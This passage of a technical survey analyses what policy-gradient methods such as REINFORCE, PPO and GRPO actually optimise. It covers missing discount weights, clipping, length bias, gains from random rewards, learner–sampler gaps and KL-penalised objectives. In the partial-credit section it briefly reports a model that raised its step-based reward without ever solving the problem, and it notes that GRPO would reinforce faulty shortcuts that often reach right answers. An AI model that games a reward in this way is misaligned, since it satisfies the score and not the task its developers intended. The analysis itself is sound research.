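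With γ = 0, Q contains only the immediate reward. The first state adds 2p(1 − p) to the update and the next adds −4p(1 − p). The program should weight the later state by γ¹ = 0, but it uses a weight of 1. The total is therefore −2p(1 − p), so p falls towards 0. The discounted return approaches −1 and the undiscounted return approaches −99, the lowest possible value of each. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that longer tasks produce similar failures with γ at 0.99 or above.

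They also reviewed eight popular algorithms, including PPO. All eight left out γᵗ, and only one of the papers that introduced them mentioned it. Two of the papers misstated which gradient they used. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise says that people have often mistaken the usual update for the gradient of the discounted return. In a revision of October 2026, Nota and Thomas specify that their proof covers the basic update on fresh data, without entropy terms or stored experience.

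### Why leaving it out often works

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the failure depends on states sharing parameters. If the policy has separate parameters for each state, the update without γᵗ still reaches the best policy. Leaving out γᵗ then changes how fast the policy improves in each state, but not which actions become more likely there. The proof assumes exact average updates and a nonzero chance of starting in each state.

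For neural networks, which share parameters between states, Wang and colleagues prove that the direction of the update gets closer to that of the true gradient as γ approaches 1, with an error at most proportional to 1 − γ. Under a further smoothness condition, the policy keeps returning to points where the true gradient is about as small as that error. But a small gradient doesn't imply a good policy, since in Nota and Thomas's example the true gradient also shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the worst one.

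Another defence is that the update may approximate the gradient of a different objective. Baxter and Bartlett's estimate of the gradient of the average reward also discounts later rewards while weighting states by how often the agent visits them. So in an endless task where the starting state soon stops affecting which states the agent visits, leaving out γᵗ gives roughly the gradient of the average reward, the objective Naik and colleagues recommend. This defence doesn't cover tasks that end, such as Nota and Thomas's examples.

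Zhang and colleagues think the gain comes from the features the network learns, because later steps help it learn useful features even if they hardly affect the discounted return. To test this, they used the difference between the two updates only to train the network's features. They also built environments in which rewards changed sign after a certain step, so that later experience was misleading about earlier choices. PPO with γᵗ did better there.

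### Reusing samples and clipping

REINFORCE needs new attempts after every change to the policy. PPO gets more out of each batch by taking several steps on the same data, even though an earlier version of the policy produced it. To correct for this, PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s). If the old policy pulled the better lever 50% of the time and the new one pulls it 60% of the time, pulls of the better lever are weighted by 1.2 and pulls of the other by 0.8. For a single choice, this correction is exact on average, though large ratios add noise.

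In a longer task, the ratio corrects for changes in the action probabilities in each state, but not for changes in how often the agent reaches the state or what happens afterwards. In Nota and Thomas's two-state task without discounting, J = pq. If the data come from a policy with p = q = 0.5, the surrogate objective that uses these ratios is 0.5p + 0.5q − 0.25. At p = q = 0.6, the surrogate gives a return of 0.35, close to the true 0.36. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, it gives 0.25, but the true return is 0.09. The surrogate has the same gradient as J at the old policy and becomes biased as the policy moves away.

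Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, therefore limits how far the policy may move in one update. Zhang and colleagues restate the guarantee behind it:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4γAε/(1 − γ)²

Here L is the surrogate's prediction, with γᵗ included, A is the size of the largest advantage, and ε is the largest KL divergence in any state between the old and new policies, which measures how far apart their action probabilities are. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, the penalty is 39,600ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so the guarantee is useless once ε is above about 0.0025. The TRPO agents in the experiments below had limits of 0.04 to 0.13 on the average divergence. The formula explains why small steps are safe, but it doesn't guarantee that steps as large as the ones these agents could take raise J.

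PPO replaces the limit with clipping. Its objective for each action is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

where A is now that action's advantage and ε is a setting, often 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.5, PPO gains nothing from raising it above 0.6. If the action had a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.012. Clipping changes the surrogate objective and biases the update, in exchange for more cautious steps.

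PPO's clipping does not guarantee cautious updates. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio equals 1 at the start of a batch, so clipping has no effect on the first step, which can move the policy well outside the clipping range. In their runs, PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit.

### Normalisation, entropy and Adam

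Programs usually normalise the advantages in a batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this steadies the size of the updates. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the direction of a single batch's update. But the standard deviation varies between batches, so batches with little spread count for more than they would in the true gradient, which biases the average update. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each prompt's answers, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this gives different questions different weights.

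An entropy bonus explicitly changes the objective by rewarding the policy for keeping its choices random, so that it continues to explore. With the bonus, the lever objective becomes 0.2 + 0.6p + βH(p), where H is the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The best p is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.6/β)). With β = 0.3, the best policy pulls the worse lever 12% of the time and earns 0.73 per pull instead of 0.8. The designer can restore the original objective only by reducing β to zero during training.

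Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If the gradient were exact and the divisors fixed, a small step would still raise J, because each parameter would still move in the direction given by its gradient. In practice, the divisors come from the same noisy data as the gradient. Adam also averages in earlier gradients, which were computed for earlier policies. This reduces noise but adds some bias when the policy is changing fast.

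### Measurements on simulated robots

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how well PPO and TRPO estimated gradients when training small networks to control simulated robots. At several points in training, the researchers approximated the "true" gradient for a humanoid robot from ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000, the number used for a normal update. The estimates were only weakly aligned with the "true" gradient, and sometimes were unrelated to it or pointed in an opposing direction. Alignment was worse later in training and on harder tasks.

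The agents still improved, which can happen even when individual gradient estimates are poor. Suppose each estimate is the true gradient plus independent noise ten times as long. The cosine of the angle between an estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 for perfect alignment, is then about 0.1. For the average of 100 such estimates, it is about 0.7. Many poor steps can therefore add up to a good one if the true gradient changes little during those steps.

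The comparison measured noise more than bias. The "true" gradient was the gradient of the surrogate objective, computed with the usual estimated advantages, so even perfect agreement with it would not have shown that the algorithms followed ∇J. Other results in the same paper bear on bias. The critic's estimates were off by about 50% on new data, even though it fitted its training targets well. The critic was still very useful as a baseline, since agents without one received just over a tenth of the reward.

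Ilyas and colleagues also compared the surrogate with the true return along the direction of each update. The two matched well early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With far larger samples, this problem mostly disappeared for TRPO, but PPO's steps still led towards lower return.

Two years later, much the same team asked why PPO outperformed TRPO. The standard PPO program contained nine changes that its paper mentioned briefly or not at all, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and lowering the step size over time. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each average below:

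| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with similar code changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the code changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the code changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with code changes but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Without the code changes, PPO lost all of its lead over TRPO on the walker task, about four-fifths of it on the hopper and three-fifths on the humanoid. TRPO with similar changes beat PPO on the humanoid by a wide margin. So most of PPO's advantage came from details missing from the usual description of the algorithm.

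The evidence on clipping is less clear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that PPO without clipping performed indistinguishably from the full algorithm. That is roughly true for the humanoid task, but on the walker task the version without clipping scored 13% lower, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Engstrom and colleagues also searched for the best combination of code changes for the version without clipping, but used the standard combination for ordinary PPO.

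These measurements are old and come from networks with two layers of 64 units, trained with small batches, so they don't show how noisy the gradients are in a large language model. The finding about code has some later support. According to the same survey, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents in a 2021 study and traced most of the variation in results to how the program normalises observations, initialises the network and lowers the step size.

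### Local improvement without a global guarantee

Expected return still explains why these algorithms work. If the advantages are accurate, a small step on fresh data from the current policy should raise J on average. Expected return also helps engineers diagnose training failures. For example, a larger batch reduces noise but does not correct a biased critic.

The prediction is only about nearby policies. Suppose a delivery robot passes through two corridors and cannot remember in the second which side it took in the first. It earns 2 for keeping right in both, 1 for keeping left in both and nothing otherwise. If it keeps right with probability p in one corridor and q in the other, then

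J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Raising p increases J only if q is above one third, and raising q increases J only if p is above one third. A robot that starts with p = q = 0.2 has an expected return of 0.72. Exact gradient ascent, with no noise or bias, moves both probabilities towards 0, so the robot learns to keep left and its expected return approaches 1. Keeping right would earn 2, but reaching that policy by small steps would first lower the expected return.

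If the robot could see which side it had taken, it could learn separately what to do after each choice. Wang and colleagues' theorem would then apply, as long as some attempts started in the second corridor after each choice, and the robot would learn to keep right. A language model has far too many states to have separate parameters for each one, so this guarantee doesn't extend to it.

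## What reinforcement learning of language models optimises

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient algorithm that developers often use to train language models on mathematics and code. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and it became popular after the company released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal in the usual way, as finding the parameters that maximise expected reward over prompts and answers. But GRPO's updates optimise something slightly different, and in simple cases we can calculate the difference exactly.

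### One step of GRPO

In GRPO, as in the earlier scheme with eight answers, a verifier marks each answer 1 or 0 and the program subtracts the group's mean. GRPO then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight answers are right, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, so a right answer's advantage changes from 0.75 to about 1.73, and a wrong answer's from −0.25 to about −0.58.

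Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update makes each token of a right answer more likely, given the text before it, and each token of a wrong answer less likely, even in steps that were correct. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO replaces PPO's critic with the group mean, which avoids training a second large network. It keeps PPO's clipping. The original version also divides each answer's contribution by its length and includes a KL penalty. Developers often drop the KL penalty when a verifier supplies the reward.

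### A rising function of the success rate

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what steps like this one optimise. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Suppose the program samples answers from the current model, gives each a weight Z, and moves the parameters along the average of Z∇log π. If Z is the reward R, this is REINFORCE, and the average update is ∇p.

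Rejection sampling throws away the wrong answers and trains on the average of the right ones. This amounts to a weight of R/p, so the average update is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. GRPO's weight is (R − p)/√(p(1 − p)), if the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to match the true ones. Subtracting p doesn't change the average, so the average update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇( 2 arcsin √p )

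Each of the three methods therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over prompts, where p is a prompt's success rate and h is some increasing function. The slope of h at p is the weight the method gives to a small improvement in that success rate.

A user who can check several answers and keep a right one might prefer another function, the chance of at least one success in k tries. This is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1). The slopes compare as follows:

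| Method or goal | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE: p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, very large groups: log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Rejection sampling, groups of 8 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, very large groups: 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Success in 8 tries | 7.5 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

The rows for groups of eight, which come from Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, are much less extreme. When p = 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer, and the program learns nothing from them. GRPO's weight at p = 0.01 is about 6.7 with groups of 64. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same arcsine function and also treats it as the objective for the whole population of answers, which a finite group only estimates.

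Group size therefore affects the objective when the program divides by the standard deviation. Gong and colleagues study a version without that division, where group size affects only the noise. For a fixed total number of answers, larger groups give a better baseline but allow fewer prompts, so an intermediate size is best.

No choice of h helps if the model never produces a right answer. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded several models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that began with a success rate of 3.5% reached 99.9%, one that began at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that began at 0% stayed at 0%.

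### Hard and easy prompts

Researchers disagree about whether GRPO favours prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, say that dividing by the standard deviation gives these prompts too much weight, which they call a difficulty bias. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) derives a weight of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on a prompt, and this weight approaches zero for the same prompts.

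Both calculations are correct, but they measure different quantities. The size of a step depends on the slope in the table multiplied by ∇p, which usually shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. When a single parameter controls p, as in the lever example, ∇p = p(1 − p). REINFORCE's step at p = 0.01 is then 4% as large as its step at p = 0.5, while for GRPO with very large groups it is 20% as large. GRPO therefore also takes smaller steps on prompts with p near 0 or 1, but its steps shrink less than REINFORCE's.

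The difference may be small with groups of a realistic size. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 prompts of this one-parameter kind, with groups of eight and starting success rates taken from real mathematics data. Prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 contributed 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO, compared with 14.3% under Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

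These results assume that rewards are 0 or 1, that every step uses fresh answers, and that the program neither clips nor divides by length. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) shows that with clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's update is still a weighted sum of ∇log π over tokens. But the weights vary between tokens, so p alone no longer determines them.

### When the choice of function matters

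With only one prompt, every increasing function of p has its maximum at p = 1, so the choice of h does not affect which model is best. The same holds for many prompts if the model can learn to solve them all. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other h to p itself, though they note that the choice may affect how training proceeds.

The choice of objective matters when improving on some prompts means doing worse on others. Suppose a specialist model solves 90% of algebra problems and 10% of geometry problems, while a generalist solves 45% of each. REINFORCE's objective is higher for the specialist, whose average p is 0.50 against the generalist's 0.45, and so is GRPO's. The average logarithm of p is higher for the generalist, and so is the average chance of at least one success in eight tries, at 0.99 against 0.78.

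Davis and Recht show how to choose weights for a given h. With groups of eight, one way to increase the chance of at least one success in eight tries is to give a weight of 8 to an answer that is the only right one in its group, and 0 to every other answer. This gives the correct gradient on average, but it wastes most of the data. When p = 0.5, only about 3% of groups have exactly one right answer.

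Developers can also change the objective through their choice of prompts. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves that every rule for sampling prompts according to their success rate corresponds to its own objective. Compared with GRPO in very large groups, the objective of succeeding at least once in k tries puts most emphasis on prompts with a success rate of 1/(2k), or about 6% for k = 8, so a developer who wants that objective could sample such prompts more often. The GRPO variant DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws others to replace them. The discarded groups have no effect on the update, so replacing them makes better use of each batch without changing the relative weight of different prompts.

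Training can raise average accuracy while making at least one success in many tries less likely. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose, but after about 300 steps the models solved fewer problems at least once in 256 tries than they had before training. Both can happen because if a problem's success rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, average accuracy hardly changes, but the chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries drops from 92% to 23%.

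Nguyen and colleagues trace the loss to interference between problems. As the models learned to solve some problems, they became less likely to solve others that the original models sometimes could. This interference does not appear in h, which describes how much each prompt's success rate counts but not how training on one prompt affects another. Their remedy is to train mainly on problems the model rarely solves.

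Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to counting a try as a success whenever its final answer is right, because a model with hundreds of tries can often reach that answer through bad reasoning. They counted a try only if a second language model also accepted the reasoning. On this measure, a model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. The result depends on how well the second model judges reasoning, which the researchers checked by hand.

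GRPO provably favours correct reasoning on average, if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose 20% of answers use correct reasoning, which succeeds 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning succeeds 30% of the time on average. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.42, so correct reasoning scores 0.48 above average and faulty reasoning 0.12 below. But a faulty shortcut that works 60% of the time also scores above average, so GRPO would make it more common.

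### The contextual-bandit argument

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that training of this kind hardly deserves to be called reinforcement learning. In the usual formal description, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds a token. Nothing else happens between the prompt and the final score. They conclude that the task is really a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice (here, the whole answer) and receives a reward. Clay and colleagues describe the task the same way.

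Samineni and colleagues then simplify GRPO's objective by dropping the KL penalty, assuming that clipping has no effect, and separating the right answers from the wrong ones. Maximising the simplified objective raises the log-probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. They compare it to filtered fine-tuning, in which a model writes answers, a verifier sorts them, and the model trains on the results with equal weights for right and wrong answers.

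They tested two small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B model | Countdown, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
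| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

Fine-tuning on both kinds of answer came close to GRPO in three of the four columns, but fell 5.5 points short on Countdown with the 1.5B model. It also came close on GSM8K with larger models, scoring 83.7% against GRPO's 82.4% on one and 91.5% against 92.1% on another. Training one of Meta's Llama models on GSM8K with GRPO lowered its score on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, from 40.8% to 34.0%, while fine-tuning it on both kinds of answer raised the score to 49.4%. These results suggest that the two methods are similar, but not that they are equivalent.

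The similarity is unsurprising given Davis and Recht's analysis. Weighting right and wrong answers equally amounts to giving rewards of 1 and −1. Without further filtering, the average update is 2∇p, so the method is REINFORCE with a different reward scale and baseline. Samineni and colleagues also drop groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. With groups of eight, this makes the slope of h 1.07 at p = 0.01, 1.98 at p = 0.5 and 1.07 at p = 0.99. The method still performs gradient ascent on an increasing function of p, but this function gives less weight than GRPO's to prompts with p near 0 or 1.

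The algebra also proves less than the title of their paper suggests, because every policy-gradient method uses a weighted sum of ∇log π, including PPO when it is used to control a simulated robot. These methods differ from ordinary supervised learning in that, as Christiano points out, the data depend on the learner's behaviour. This is true of both GRPO and filtered fine-tuning, because the model writes the answers it trains on. Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers below a length limit, and attribute most of the method's success to using fresh answers from the current model.

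Samineni and colleagues also criticise GRPO for giving every token in an answer the same credit. This makes learning noisy, since a good step in a wrong answer is penalised, but it is not in itself a bias. When the only reward comes at the end and is undiscounted, the return from every token onward equals the final score, so REINFORCE would also give every token the same credit.

### Tools and partial credit

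The bandit description no longer fits when a model uses tools, because the task becomes a sequential decision problem in the ordinary sense. A model fixing a program might run a test, read the error message, change a file and run the test again. The error message comes from the environment, so the next state depends on more than the model's tokens. An early action, such as deleting a file, can also limit what the model can do later.

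The update rule can stay the same, however. REINFORCE's derivation doesn't require knowing the environment's probabilities, so a program can give the final score to every token the model wrote and leave the tool's output out of the update. The h(p) analysis still applies, with p now the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, averaged over whatever the tools might return. GRPO is still a weighted form of fine-tuning on the model's own attempts. But in an attempt with fifty tool calls, a good decision gets the same score as the other forty-nine, so there is more to gain from estimating the value of intermediate states.

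A reward that gives partial credit changes the objective, because the expected reward is no longer the success rate. Clay and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on one problem from a 2025 American mathematics competition, which it initially solved 4% of the time. A reward for the right answer alone raised the success rate to 10%, while a reward that also gave credit for each of five intermediate steps raised it to 92%.

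Clay and colleagues also tried the step-by-step reward on a version of the model they had first trained to avoid the right answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem, so the algorithm had raised expected reward without raising p. They conclude that a detailed enough reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never produces. Their evidence for difficult reasoning comes from a single problem with hand-picked steps and a model that could already solve it occasionally.

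### Length bias

The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two of eight answers are right, so that the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. The weight on each token then depends on the length of the answer:

| Answer | Weight per token at 100 tokens | Weight per token at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.0173 | 0.0043 |
| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.0014 |

Training therefore favours shorter answers among correct ones and longer answers among incorrect ones. No function of the success rate p can describe this effect, because two models with the same p can write answers of different lengths and so get different updates.

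The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained without supervised fine-tuning first, reported that its answers grew steadily longer during training. Many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may have caused some of the growth. They also found the same division in several popular open-source PPO programs, even though PPO's published objective does not include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it does no harm because every text has the same length.

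Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division by length and by the standard deviation. This stopped wrong answers from growing longer without reducing the model's accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer without getting more accurate.

Samineni and colleagues provide further evidence from their Countdown runs. Under GRPO, and under fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers, wrong answers first got shorter and then substantially longer, while right answers grew only slightly. When they trained on right answers alone, lengths hardly changed.

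Removing the bias does not change everything that researchers had linked to it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training only on right answers with training only on wrong ones, then repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO. The performance trends were the same, so the division by length cannot have caused them. Longer answers can be useful, and then even an unbiased algorithm would favour them. But not all of the extra length is useful. Zhao and colleagues cut one model's average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and its accuracy across five benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

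### Gains from random rewards

Some models have improved when the reward contained no information about whether answers were right, as Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review by Clay and colleagues of research on faulty verifiers, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They add that even rewards that favoured wrong answers produced substantial gains.

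Expected return cannot explain these results. If the reward is independent of the answer, every policy has the same expected reward, and without clipping, GRPO's average update is zero. If the reward favours wrong answers, increasing expected reward should make the model worse.

Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping was responsible. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) sets out the idea formally. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and the clipping range is 20%, its lower limit is 0.72 and its upper limit is 1.08. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, clipping can stop the token's probability from falling but not from rising. A rare token's probability can reach both limits, so clipping can stop it in either direction. Under random rewards, the model may then drift towards whatever it already does most often. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes writing code as part of its reasoning, which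 seems to help it with mathematics.

A competing explanation for the gains from random rewards is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

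Other researchers object that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and report that random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen family. They think random rewards help models that are already strong. In earlier experiments, Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse.

Part of the gain may also come from the format of the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with no further training, scored 50.6% on a 500-problem test with its usual prompt template and 69.0% when given only the question. A model that learned only to cope better with its template could therefore appear to have learned a lot of mathematics.

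Clay and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether the choice of training prompts matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied conversations. Training on the mathematics problems improved the model's mathematics scores. Training on the conversations barely changed its score on one benchmark and lowered it on another.

OLMo 3, a later model in the OLMo family, got worse with both sets of prompts. With the broad set, its answers became more random, and its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions all collapsed. With the 100 mathematics problems, its answers became slightly less random. Its mathematics score, on GSM8K, fell from 86% to about 32%, while the other two scores fell by only two or three points.

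Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if its most likely answers are right. This explanation fits Qwen well but OLMo less well, since OLMo solves 86% of GSM8K and so should mostly have good tendencies to strengthen. The two sets of prompts in the experiment also differed in size and subject, so it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

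Samineni and colleagues suggest instead that random rewards mainly disturb advantage estimates that the model doesn't need. This doesn't follow from their experiments, because their fine-tuning works without GRPO's exact weights but still uses a verifier to separate right answers from wrong ones. Random rewards remove the information about which answers are right.

Of these explanations, contamination has the most direct support for Qwen's results on MATH-500, but it can't explain any gains that hold up on benchmarks a model has never seen. Clipping can produce a bias in the right direction, but the size of that bias is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A gain on an old benchmark, especially with a Qwen model, is poor evidence that the intended reward caused it, but this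 doesn't mean that rewards don't matter in general.

### Two copies of the same model

The derivation of h(p) also assumes that the model that generates the answers is the same one that the program updates. Most systems, however, run two copies of the model. The sampler uses software designed to generate text quickly, while the learner uses different software to recompute the probabilities of that text and calculate gradients. Even with the same parameters, the two copies can give slightly different probabilities because they round numbers or order their calculations differently.

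Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, define the gap for a token as

δ = log π_learner − log π_sampler

The program needs to correct for this gap because the sampler generates the answers. The full correction is the product of two ratios. The first is PPO's usual ratio, which measures how the learner has changed since it received the answers. The second is e^δ, which differs from 1 even before the first update. Small gaps can add up over a long answer. If the gap is typically 0.01 per token and its sign varies at random, the total over 10,000 tokens is typically about 1, so the two copies' probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of about 2.7.

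Without a correction, the average update is in general not the gradient of either the learner's or the sampler's success rate. The gap between their probabilities can also grow during training. Suppose the learner gives a token a lower probability than the sampler does. If the token appears in a wrong answer, the update lowers the learner's probability further, which widens the gap if the sampler stays fixed. The update narrows the gap if the token appears in a right answer, so the size of the gap is not enough to predict whether training will widen it.

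Li and colleagues studied runs in which both copies used 4-bit numbers, which are fast but imprecise. Gap-widening updates became more common on tokens in wrong answers well before most tokens showed a large gap. The affected tokens were concentrated in short stretches of text, so they didn't show up in averages over whole answers. When the runs collapsed, one token in twenty in the larger model had a gap of −10.94 or lower, which means the learner's probability for that token was at least 56,000 times lower than the sampler's.

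Their remedy weakens updates in the affected stretches that would widen the gap between the learner and the sampler. It also adds a term that pulls the learner back towards the sampler on right answers. In the tests, training remained stable and was as accurate as with 16-bit numbers, and answers were generated up to 2.3 times as fast. But the remedy changes the objective again, because a token's weight now depends on where the learner and the sampler disagree as well as on whether the answer was right.

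## Formulations that replace the maximised expected sum

When a language model's reward comes from a model of people's preferences, trainers usually subtract a KL penalty from it. The stated goal is then

J_β(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model (usually the model as it was before this stage of training), and β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers that π generates. When β = 0, the objective is the expected reward. When β is positive, the objective also depends on how the policy distributes probability across answers, and using it presupposes that the reference model's behaviour is worth preserving.

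### The best policy under a KL penalty

Putting both terms under one average gives

J_β(π) = −β E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β ]

Now define a new policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it gives

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so π* is the only optimum.

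Suppose there are two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. The probability of the better answer under the best policy depends on β and on the reference model:

| | Better answer starts at 50% | Better answer starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.003 |
| β = 0.1 | over 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Plain maximisation | 1 | 1 |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief, e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. Training then approximates π* with a neural network. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of states and notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the standard justification of variational inference, a way of approximating a distribution that is hard to compute.

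The formula helps explain why preference-trained models can stay fluent and varied. If one answer has the highest reward, plain maximisation puts all the probability on it, so an ideal model asked for a poem would always write the same one. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made the output less fluent or less diverse.

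The formula also explains why a trained model inherits so much from its reference. Two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds, and an answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. Clay and colleagues accordingly describe this kind of training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. But training may not find π*, the best policy, because it can't reinforce a good answer that the model never generates.

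The Bayesian reading also helps by separating the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Suppose a chatbot must never swear but should otherwise behave as before. The target is the reference model with every answer that contains a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Developers can fine-tune the model towards this target, or leave the model unchanged and discard any answer that contains a swear word.

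Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. One can still write the objective as an expected reward, with

r′(y) = r(y) + β[ log π_ref(y) − log π(y) ]

but this "reward" changes whenever the policy changes. They also argue from results. Maximising reward without the penalty degrades a language model, while another method, which minimises a distance to the target distribution and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as the penalised objective. They infer that closeness to the target explains the success.

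The first half of that argument doesn't always hold, because developers often drop the penalty when a verifier supplies the reward. Such a verifier gives every right answer a score of 1, so maximising expected reward alone doesn't require the model to settle on one of them. A very small penalty would single out one of the many optimal policies, the reference model's distribution restricted to right answers. The argument is stronger for finely graded rewards, where one answer is likely to outscore all the others.

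The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that using it often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference policy. At the same distance, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward used in training, but no higher on the true reward which that training reward stood for.

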